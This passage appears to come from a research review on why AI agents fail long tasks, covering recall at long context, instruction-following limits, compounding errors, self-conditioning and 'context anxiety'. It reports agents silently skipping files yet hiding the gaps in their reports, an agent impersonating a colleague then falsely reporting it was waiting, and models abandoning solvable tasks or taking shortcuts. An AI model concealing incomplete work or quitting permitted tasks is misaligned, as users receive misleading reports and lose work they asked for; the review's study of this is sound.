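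The weight the model placed on the correct statement predicted these failures much better than length did. Across the five models, it explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, compared with 2% to 8% for length. Liu did not manipulate the weights directly, so this is a correlation.

Liu's results with competing statements are weaker evidence than they look. Liu chose the statements' subjects at random, so some gave the river a different code, and a 32,000-token context contained about 50 of these contradictions on average. Nothing in the text showed which code was correct, so even a careful reader could only have guessed. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens without any contradiction, accuracy was 97% to 100%. Every longer context with competing statements contained at least one contradiction, so we can't tell from Liu's results how similar but compatible statements affect accuracy at those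 lengths. A contract review contains many compatible statements, since 120 suppliers can have 120 different notice periods without contradicting each other. Chroma's distractors are closer to that case, and they did lower performance.

Both papers found that a model can usually retrieve a fact from a long stretch of unrelated filler. They disagree about whether masking the filler shows that length alone also makes the model worse at using the fact. Liu argues that masking creates long gaps between token positions, which models do not encounter in training. In the retrieval task, masking the filler at 32,000 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible caused no loss.

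Blank space turned out not to be neutral either. Liu gave the same model multiple-choice questions with 4,096 tokens of different fillers:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Visible blank space | 36.0% |

This is a good argument against treating masking or blank space as a pure test of length. It does not show that length is harmless when the model has to reason, because Liu's multiple-choice tests with visible neutral text stopped at 4,096 tokens. Du and colleagues found large losses at 7,500 tokens and above with ordinary essays, but either the length of the essays or their distracting content could have caused them. Settling the dispute would require testing the same models on the reasoning tasks with 30,000 tokens of neutral text. Even those results might not apply to today's agents, because the largest losses in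 both papers come mostly from far smaller models than the ones agents now use.

### Recall in newer models

In the preprint *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested recall at much greater lengths. Eliav generated a fictional world of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could have learned the facts in training. The tests presented the same facts as headed lists, plain lines, prose or tables. At each length, a model answered 20 questions about stated facts, three times each. Eliav also asked questions with false premises, such as whether a star had a certain width when the width given was wrong.

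Up to a nominal 64,000 tokens, all five models recalled at least 98% of the facts in every format. Beyond that, their results diverged:

| Model | Nominal length in tokens | Recall, worst to best format | Refusals on false-premise questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 128,000 | 38.3% to 86.7% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 256,000 | 85.0% to 96.7% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 512,000 | 66.7% to 86.7% | 78.8% |
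| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 256,000 | 90.0% to 95.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 512,000 | 93.3% to 100% | 25.0% |

Window size did not predict the decline. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both have windows of one million tokens, but only Gemini still recalled nearly everything at the longest length. The layout of the text also mattered, though no format was best for every model. The nominal lengths are approximate because the token count depended on the format. The longest version took up about 512,000 tokens as tables but 374,000 as plain lines.

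Many failures were visible. When Eliav presented the longest text to Claude Sonnet 5 as headed lists, about three quarters of its wrong answers said there was not enough information. None of the models invented an answer in 5,760 attempts at questions about facts that the text never stated. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that refused to answer every question would also never invent a fact. In the contract review, an agent that overlooked the notice clause in contract 12 might report that the contract has no notice period. The company would learn that the agent had found nothing, but would not know that it had missed the clause.

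High recall scores are weak evidence that a model won't skip steps. Each question is about one fact from one named item, so the test never requires the model to go through all 8,780 items and do something with each. A model could answer every question correctly and still stop halfway through a complete review. Recall scores also can't measure what happens to files that an agent never opens.

Claude Sonnet 5 recalled at least 98% of Eliav's facts at lengths up to 64,000 tokens, but it left files unread in 75 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. The three larger folders account for only 60 runs, so at least 15 of those 75 were on the two smallest folders, which held fewer than 54,000 tokens each.

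Harder long-context benchmarks have related limits. Chroma describes MRCR, in which a model must find a particular occurrence among several similar requests in a conversation, and Graphwalks, in which it must follow connections through a network. A longer Graphwalks input means a larger network, so a lower score may reflect a harder problem as well as a longer text. AbsenceBench comes closer to skipped steps because it tests whether a model notices that text is missing, but it doesn't test whether a model discloses gaps in its own work. Chroma reports that performance on AbsenceBench also falls as the input grows.

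### Following many instructions at once

A model that recalls facts well may still fail to follow a long list of instructions. In another experiment, Eliav asked the same five models to write a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word limit, a set number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule.

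Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20 and 23.8% with 40. With 80 rules it never followed them all, and the best of the other models did so in 1.9% of essays. Even 160 short rules take up only a tiny part of a million-token window, so lack of room does not explain the failures.

Some decline is inevitable when an essay passes only if it follows every rule. If Sonnet had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, and its errors had been independent, it would have followed all 40 in about 77% of essays. It did so in only 23.8%, which suggests that it also followed individual rules less reliably. However, the rules may have interfered with each other, because the essay had to fit all the required words within its word limit.

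Leaving out a required word resembles skipping a step, while using a banned word is closer to doing a step badly. Eliav's score for perfect essays combines the two. IFScale, an earlier benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), used only required words, between 10 and 500 of them. A model can break one of these rules by omitting the word or by writing a variant of it, and only the omission is like a skipped step. According to Eliav's summary of the results for 20 models, the strongest performed steadily up to a certain number of instructions and then declined faster.

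Newer models may do much better on that test. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a 2026 version of IFScale and claims roughly a tenfold improvement within a year, though Arize is a software vendor. The claim doesn't necessarily contradict Eliav's results, because a model can be very accurate on individual rules and still rarely follow all of them. If a model follows each of 160 rules 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of them in about 4% of its attempts.

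Some models follow the rules at the top of a list least reliably, as they would if they tended to forget their earliest instructions, but others do not. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) shuffles the list to separate a rule's position from its difficulty, and reports worse performance on later rules. It also notes that errors in IFScale were more common in the last third of the list than in the first. In another study that it cites, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed keyword instructions more often when they came earlier in the prompt, while some other models did the opposite. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compares five positions in the files of standing instructions that coding agents load, and finds no detectable effect of position, though the test could have missed a small one.

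A rule's position in a list is a poor substitute for how long ago an agent received it during a long run, though. In these experiments, the model receives all the rules together before it starts. They do not reproduce the situation of an agent reviewing contracts, which has to follow an instruction after hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool results have come in.

### Agents with long histories

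Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested agents that had to remember an earlier task after a long interruption (*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, 2025). They split each of 56 tasks on live websites into two halves. The second half left out a detail that the agent could recover only from the first, such as which airport the user meant by "that airport". Between the halves, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context held between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. The agent then had to continue from the web page where the last unrelated task had ended.

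Without the inserted records, agents succeeded in 40% to 50% of attempts. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. Models have improved a lot since, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

The inserted records described other web tasks in the same form as the original, and success dropped steeply as soon as any were present. In many failures the agent continued the most recent unrelated task, for example looking for restaurants when the user had asked for a map of an amusement park. The user had made the forgotten request after all the inserted tasks, so it was still recent. Competition from similar material could therefore explain much of the decline.

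Chung and colleagues also recorded how each attempt ended. A "false end" is an attempt in which the agent chose to stop before completing all the required steps.

| Model | Success | False end | Reached the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8% | 16.4% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 6.9% | 77.0% |
| Llama 4 | 27.0% | 11.6% | 61.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 2.7% | 62.5% |

Most failed agents repeated the same action or wandered around the wrong website until they reached the step limit. Chung and colleagues found no clear trend in the types of error as the history grew, so the lower success rate isn't evidence that longer contexts cause more early stopping.

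Some false ends look like skipped steps. One agent followed the instruction to search a cruise company's website but dropped the requested route from Miami to the Bahamas, and stopped after a general search. Others stopped because they wrongly concluded that the task was impossible, and an agent may report that conclusion to the user. The category does not record whether the agent told the user what was missing, so it cannot show how often agents skip steps silently.

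Stopping early was much more common among search agents. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models, with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, on difficult questions that required repeated searches. As their contexts grew, the models increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer while expressing doubt about it in their reasoning, long before the window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53.4% of Qwen3.5's ended in one of these two ways.

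Harder questions take longer to research, so long runs could fail more often because their questions were harder. Xia and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting questions by how often each model solved them. Giving up and doubtful wrong answers were common among the failures even on questions that the model usually answered correctly. The researchers then used a language model to label the steps in which an agent made no progress. At similar context lengths, agents with more of these steps were generally more likely to give up or give a doubtful wrong answer. These outcomes were also more common at longer context lengths when the share of unproductive steps was similar.

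Telling the agents to keep searching barely helped. Up to two such prompts lowered GLM-4.7's rate of stopping on BrowseComp from 58.2% to 57.8%. Summarising the context whenever it reached 32,000 tokens cut the rate to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%, though the agent also made more than twice as many tool calls. This suggests that agents stopped partly because failed searches had accumulated in the context, and not just because the questions were difficult.

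An agent that gives up tells the user so, but an agent that answers despite doubts may not mention them. In an example from Xia and colleagues, the agent notes in its reasoning that it could not fully verify one detail in the question, but its answer is only a number. A user who sees only the answer would not know that the check was incomplete. Some of these endings therefore resemble silent skips, but Xia and colleagues categorize them by the agent's reasoning, not by what it told the user.

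*LOCA-bench* (2026) controls the growth of the context more directly. It keeps the meaning of the task the same while enlarging the environment, for example by adding data the agent has to search. Performance generally fell as the environment grew. But a larger environment can also require more actions, so the decline may come from the extra steps as well as the extra text.

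## How errors build up with the number of steps

Every step is another chance to make a mistake, so an agent that sometimes makes errors would fail more often on longer tasks even if it had perfect recall and ample room in its context window.

### The basic law

Suppose a task requires H steps, the agent carries out each one correctly with probability r, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance that the first two are both right is r × r, and the chance that all H are right is:

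probability of success = r^H

The quantity r is the agent's per-step reliability. To find the horizon at which success drops to one half, set r^H = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln(r) = ln(0.5), so:

half-success horizon = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(r) ≈ 0.693 ÷ (1 − r)

The approximation works when r is close to 1, because ln(r) is then close to −(1 − r).

| Per-step reliability | Success at 10 steps | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps | Half-success horizon |
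|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets it run ten times as many steps before its chance of success falls to half, though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

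Under this law, a run succeeds only if every step is correct. An agent that is 99% reliable on each contract would review all 120 correctly in only 30% of runs, but it would average just 1.2 mistakes per run. A company that wants a table of terms could still use most of that work. But if each step builds on the one before, as in a running total, one early mistake can make the final result useless.

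### When the law breaks down

Reliability can differ from one run to the next. Suppose an agent always reads typed contracts correctly but has a reliability of 0.98 on poor scans. Half of the company's folders hold 100 typed contracts each, and the other half hold 100 scans each. The average reliability is 0.99, so the law predicts success on 37% of folders. The true figure is 57%, because the agent succeeds on every typed folder and on 13% of the scanned ones. When reliability varies between runs in this way, applying the law to the average underestimates the success rate.

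Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They suggest that long runs tend to either go well or go badly wrong and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

Recovery also raises success above the law's prediction. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its mistakes has an effective reliability of 0.999, so it completes 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%. If reliability drops during a run, success falls below the prediction. An agent with a reliability of 0.99 for 50 steps and 0.97 for the next 50 completes all 100 steps 13% of the time.

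Measured success rates fall both above and below the law's predictions. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) chains up to 20 subtasks in simulated web services, where an agent might have to renew an expired password token and then fetch a reading. The 19 models passed 93% of the individual subtasks. Multiplying the pass rates of the subtasks in each 20-part chain predicts about 41% success, but the models achieved 74%.

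Much of that gap may come from how the chains are built and graded. The grader checks an earlier subtask only if something later depends on it. Successful agents typically finished a nominal 20-subtask chain in just 14 calls, so the chains required fewer steps than their labels suggest. The 74% also excludes chains that no model ever passed, and including them lowers it to 61%.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a steeper decline than the law predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but its actual rate was 22.2%. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to persist in an error once they make it. But the average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the 34% the same calculation gives. Averaging over strong and weak models raises the long-task average above the prediction, just as mixing typed and scanned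 folders does, so we can't tell from these figures whether errors compound faster than the law predicts.

### Errors that agents don't repair

Recovery depends on noticing that something is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

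They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Under the law, this would count as one or two bad steps out of about a hundred.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly concludes that the main problem is that agents fail to see and undo their first error, not that they make errors often. However, Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their data cannot show how often agents repair a mistake and go on to succeed. They also used Claude to annotate the trajectories, and it rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the runs.

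Uncorrected errors complicate comparisons of long and short runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. Such a run is long because the agent kept failing, so a link between long runs and failure doesn't show that length caused the failure.

### Long tasks with no planning

An agent can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan or lacked the necessary knowledge. Sinha and colleagues designed a task to remove both causes. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

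Seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did this task without writing any reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free by turn 15. If its accuracy per turn were constant, it would have to be about 95% to produce that result, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn.

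The models became less reliable during the run. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just one early mistake carried forward. Models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did only one of these. The main difficulty was therefore keeping the total up to date while doing both.

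### How past errors lead to new ones

Reliability could have fallen because of context rot, since the conversation grew with every turn. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The length stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

When the history contained no errors, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, as expected from context rot, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this effect, in which a model's past mistakes make new ones more likely. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a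 text will tend to continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to do it. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training may have taught them to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They also worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers, and the harness removed their old reasoning from the context. Gemma3 models that were prompted to reason step by step, but not trained to, still showed the effect.

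Most current agents run on models trained to reason before they answer, so self-conditioning may be weaker in them. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks with realistic tasks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. This evidence is rougher because they judged written descriptions and had no controlled history for comparison.

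Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a whole list of words at once and looked for the longest list they could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. The leading reasoning models of 2025 did far better:

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Error rate per step implied by the law |
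|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's, but the implied per-step reliabilities are 99.99% and 99.81%, a difference that would be hard to detect in a short test. Adding numbers is an unusually uniform task. A real agent's steps vary in difficulty, so these counts can't be used to predict how many contracts or files it could process.

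### Steps or length

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length, using nine models and 10,664 trajectories. In three of the four tasks, the model receives a series of operations: updating account balances, following a variable through reassignments, or editing a short string. In the fourth, it has to call a tool repeatedly to follow a hidden chain from one point to the next.

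Mittal presented the same operations from the first three tasks in different ways, called regimes, with 2 to 32 operations. The slopes below are the change in the log-odds of success each time the number of operations doubled. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a slope of −0.69 means each doubling halved the odds.

| Regime | What the model receives | Slope | Odds after each doubling |
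|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 64% of previous |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with a shortened history and a carried-over state | −0.69 | 50% of previous |
| Padded | All operations in a single turn | −0.40 | 67% of previous |

If a model succeeded 90% of the time with two operations in each regime, these slopes would reduce its success rate to about 61%, 36% and 65% respectively with 32 operations. The actual starting points differed, and the natural regime had the highest success rate at every horizon.

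Mittal concludes that the number of steps, rather than the length of the context, drives the decline. A shorter history made the decline steeper, which is the opposite of what one would expect from context rot. Putting everything in one turn did not significantly change the slope, so the back-and-forth of a conversation did not explain the decline either.

However, the compressed regime is a poor test of length because, as Mittal acknowledges, it also removes what the agent produced during the run. The steeper decline may just reflect the loss of that material. Shortening the context can help when the removed material isn't needed. When Sinha and colleagues cut the history to the most recent turns, Gemma3 12B kept going for longer. Their task required only the latest total, so the cut removed nothing necessary and left fewer of the model's own mistakes in the context.

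A cleaner test would add irrelevant text while keeping the operations and the agent's notes the same, but none of the three regimes does this. The longest runs contained only 32 short operations. The results therefore show that performance can fall over many steps without a very long context, though a very long context could still lower it too.

The choice of models also limits the result. The three proprietary models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are all small and now old. The open-weight models range from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters, but the largest, DeepSeek-V3, dates from 2024. In 21% of trajectories, the model wrote at least one reply that the harness could not read as a valid action, so part of the decline comes from formatting errors.

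### A single reliability for every task

Mittal reports that the law's curve fits better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the tool-calling task, the decline often looks more like a sudden drop. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every attempt at two and four steps and in 87% at eight. If reliability had stayed constant, it would have succeeded in 0.87², or 76%, of attempts at 16 steps, but it succeeded in only 13%. Every rate in that task is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 attempts per combination, but random variation can hardly explain a gap that large.

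Mittal then uses the law to estimate agents' success on real benchmarks. From a mean reliability of 0.61, he projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61 to the power of 8 is about 2%. A constant reliability would have to be 0.90 to give 42% at 8 steps and 0.986 to give 24% at 100, so no single value produces both figures.

The projections could make sense if Mittal applied the law to each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results. Some combinations had reliabilities close to 1 and others close to 0. The 24% at 100 steps would then be an average over some combinations that almost always succeed and most that almost always fail, so a company could not use it as the chance that its own agent will finish a 100-step job.

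### Failures in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents fail when their memory fills up. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. A run processed about 25 million tokens, but the harness showed the model only the latest 30,000 at any time. The agent could save notes outside the context.

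Across the averages for nine models, the correlation between the day a model stopped selling and the day its memory first became full was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory was full. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger memories did worse.

"Full" here means the 30,000-token cap that Backlund and Petersson imposed, though the models' own windows held between 100,000 and 2 million tokens. Sales stopped weeks after the context had stopped growing, so its growth is an unlikely cause. Lost information is harder to rule out, because the harness kept dropping older messages once the memory was full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling only after that point. A correlation of nine averages, each from five runs, can't show whether the agents were missing something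 they needed.

The trajectories suggest a more specific cause. Agents typically assumed that an order had arrived as soon as its delivery date came, although the goods might come later that day. When restocking failed, they tried to fix a problem that waiting would have solved. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. Agents rarely recovered. One that did, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent, gave up early in its run, noticed hundreds of messages later that its products had been delivered after its attempt to restock, and started selling again.

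### What goes wrong in longer tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet on increasingly long tasks in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success tended to hold up on slightly longer tasks and then drop sharply. In the robot setting, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% at the shortest level to 40.7% at the next. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the second level would have to be nearly 12 times as long as the first to explain that drop. Combining tasks probably made them harder as well as longer, for example by requiring a robot to put down one cube before picking up another.

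A language model then classified 1,995 failed runs by cause. It attributed 64.9% of the GPT model's failures and 46.5% of Claude's to planning errors, such as a missing or badly ordered sub-step. It attributed 18.3% of the GPT model's failures and 2.2% of Claude's to memory limitation, meaning the agent could no longer retrieve relevant information, for instance because the history had outgrown the context window. Most of Claude's other failures involved misreading the environment or the instructions.

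By these figures, a full context window is a minor cause of failure, at least for Claude, but the paper reports them inconsistently. Its headline chart attributes 27.5% of failures to a group of causes that includes memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. The detailed results give 20.8% for the GPT model and 6.6% for Claude, which average to about 15%. The headline figure is close to the sum of the two percentages. One caption also names the models as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

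The model attributed only 0.1% of failures to the build-up of earlier errors. This seems to contradict the evidence for self-conditioning, but the model chose the cause closest to the point where a run went wrong, so a bad plan that led to ten further mistakes would count as a planning error. Wang, Bai and colleagues also claim that memory and planning problems account for a larger share of failures as tasks get longer, but they don't break down the causes by task length.

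### From failed steps to skipped steps

The r^H law describes steps that go wrong, and it fits skipped steps poorly. About a third of the runs in OverclaimBench touched every file. If agents missed files independently, a one-third chance of completing a 100-file folder would require a per-file reliability of about 0.989, and about 85% of the incomplete runs would miss only one or two files. But Claude Fable 5 left 59 of 100 files unopened in one audit, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened just one of 240 proofs. Independent slips would almost never produce gaps that large, so it is more likely that the agents stopped reading.

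Agents sometimes skip steps because they leave them out of the plan. In an example from Wang, Bai and colleagues, a user wanted several statistics about a county's high schools, including enrollment, test scores and the largest school. The agent wrote one query that counted only the schools with high poverty, and never attempted the other parts. A longer request gives an agent more parts to leave out, but a per-step error rate can't be used to predict which ones it will leave out or explain why.

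The law also has no term for what the agent tells the user. A simple extension adds one:

probability of a misleading report = (1 − r^H) × share of incomplete runs that the agent does not disclose

Suppose an agent skips each of the 120 contracts independently with a probability of 1%. It will skip at least one contract in 70% of runs. If it hides the gap in 80% of those runs, as agents did in OverclaimBench, 56% of the company's reports will be misleading. Always admitting the gap would prevent these misleading reports, but the agent would still skip just as many contracts.

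A run's final answer can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the steps. In *APIFlow-Bench*, excluding chains that no model passed, 77% of failing runs did the work correctly and failed only in the final answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs by one multi-agent system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent partway through, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

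## What agents believe about the room they have left

An agent may also leave work undone because it wrongly believes it is running out of room. Context anxiety is the name for giving up, hurrying or economising because of this mistaken belief. Unless the harness displays how many tokens the agent has used, the model can only guess from the text in its context. "Belief" here is shorthand for what the model writes and does, and "anxiety" does not imply that the model feels anything.

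People use the term for three different behaviours. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) applies it to a model that hurries to finish because it thinks it is near its context limit. For example, an agent reviewing contracts might skim the last 40 when it had room to read them all. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that abandons a problem it could solve because the answer seems too long. Such an agent might decline to write a table with 120 rows. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), a report from NVIDIA, applies it to a model that compacts its context earlier than it needs to.

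Hurrying is the most likely to cause silent skips, because a hurried agent still delivers a report that looks finished.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Devin

Cognition had to rework its coding agent, Devin, when it adopted Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model approached its context limit, it began to summarise its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. That would be sensible near a real limit, but the model also took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave its wrong estimates as precise figures.

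In the contract review, an agent with a 200,000-token window has used 115,000 tokens after 40 contracts. The remaining 85,000 are enough for 34 more. If the agent estimates that 20,000 remain, it will expect to have room for only eight more.

Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes to itself near the end of its context window, and sometimes spent more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem. Early in a session it ran many tool calls in parallel, but it became more cautious as the limit approached.

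Telling the model at the start of the conversation not to wrap up early wasn't enough, so Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Cognition also switched on the model's million-token window but capped actual use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally.

This is the most informative detail in Cognition's account, because the usable room was still only 200,000 tokens. If only the apparent limit changed, the shortcuts came from the model's estimate of its limit rather than a real shortage. But these are a developer's observations, not a controlled experiment. Cognition doesn't report how many tasks went unfinished before and after the change, and it altered other parts of Devin in the same rebuild. It also doesn't describe what Devin told users about the unfinished work, so it's unclear how many of the shortcuts were silent skips.

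### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

Igbinedion and colleagues ran a more systematic test with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so two disks need 3 moves, ten need 1,023 and twelve need 4,095. The same simple procedure solves every size, but the written answer roughly doubles in length with each added disk.

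Six models from 2025 each attempted 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes from 2 to 12 disks, giving 1,585 usable answers. The prompt asked for the reasoning, followed by the complete list of moves. A language-model judge searched the reasoning for claims that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. Igbinedion and colleagues classed a failure as "anxiety-driven" if the model abandoned the task with such a claim, and as "capability-driven" if it tried and got the moves wrong.

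| Model | Failures attributed to context anxiety | Estimated tokens to write a 12-disk answer | Output limit in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 102,000 | 64,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 53,000 | 60,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 53,000 | 60,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 53,000 | 128,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 102,000 | 64,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 53,000 | 65,536 |

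The token estimates use the paper's figures of about 25 tokens per move for the Claude models and 13 for the others. At that rate, the two Claude models could not have written out a 12-disk answer, so the worry was justified, although Igbinedion and colleagues describe every puzzle as within the limits. But their accuracy table also shows Sonnet 4.5 solving 2% of the 12-disk puzzles, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

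Justified worry can't explain the whole result. Judging from the accuracy table, 12-disk puzzles made up about 35% of Sonnet 3.7's failures. Even if the judge flagged all of those, it must also have flagged about 59% of the failures on smaller puzzles to reach the overall rate of 73.4%.

The judge's errors matter more for the low figures. The method section describes a panel of judges, but according to an appendix, the main results came from a single one. When Igbinedion and colleagues repeated the classification with six judges, pairs of judges agreed 77.9% of the time. They also compared the detector with human annotators on 50 reasoning traces. It flagged 21.2% of the traces that the humans considered free of context anxiety and missed 20.0% of those that the humans flagged. The three lowest shares in the table are all below the 21.2% false-positive rate, so false positives alone could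 account for them.

These models gave up openly. The prompt asked them to show their reasoning, so anyone looking for the full list of moves could see that it was missing. The same decision could become a silent skip in an agent whose user sees only a one-page brief.

### Whether a wrong estimate makes models give up

Igbinedion and colleagues propose that a model gives up because it overestimates how many tokens the answer will take. They found that models' estimates were about 24% above the actual count in answers with signs of context anxiety, and 19% below it in the others.

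However, they asked for the estimate after the model had answered, by showing it its finished solution and asking it to count the tokens. That measures how well a model judges the length of existing text, but the explanation requires the model to forecast the length before giving up. If the model had stopped after 20 moves, it was estimating the length of those 20 moves, not the thousand it left out.

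An error of 24% is also too small to explain these failures. A model that overestimates a task's length by 24% will wrongly conclude that it lacks room only if the task needs more than about 81% of the limit (1 ÷ 1.24). For DeepSeek R1, a 10-disk answer takes about 13,300 tokens, or 22% of its limit. A 24% overestimate would make that 16,500, leaving more than 43,000 tokens for reasoning. Yet 12-disk puzzles account for less than a third of R1's failures, so it must have given up on many smaller ones.

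R1 may have assumed a much lower limit, since the prompt didn't state one, or it may have considered a thousand-line answer unreasonable whatever the limit. The judge counted remarks that the answer would be "impractical" as well as remarks that it would not fit, so the results don't show whether R1 misjudged how much room it had or was reluctant to write long lists.

The small size of the security audit's folder counts against context anxiety as an explanation for some of the skipping in OverclaimBench. The folder would have filled less than 2% of Claude Fable 5's context window, so the model would have had to underestimate its space by a factor of more than 50 to think the folder wouldn't fit.

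### What context anxiety costs

After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, Igbinedion and colleagues found that accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the judge detected context anxiety. Part of this gap is automatic, since a model that declines to write the moves cannot get them right. Among correct answers, those with signs of context anxiety were about 2,300 tokens (54%) longer. The anxiety may have made the models less concise, but a longer answer also gives the judge more chances to find signs of it.

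They repeated the test with shortest paths through grids. They estimated that the longest answer needed about 7,000 tokens, far below every model's limit, so the models had enough room. Accuracy was again lower when the judge detected context anxiety. But correct answers with anxious remarks were shorter than correct answers without them, whereas in the first task they were longer.

Training could reduce the behaviour. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no worried remarks, using only the reasoning and not the final moves. They trained on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested on odd numbers, then compared the model with a copy trained on all correct solutions, including those with worried remarks.

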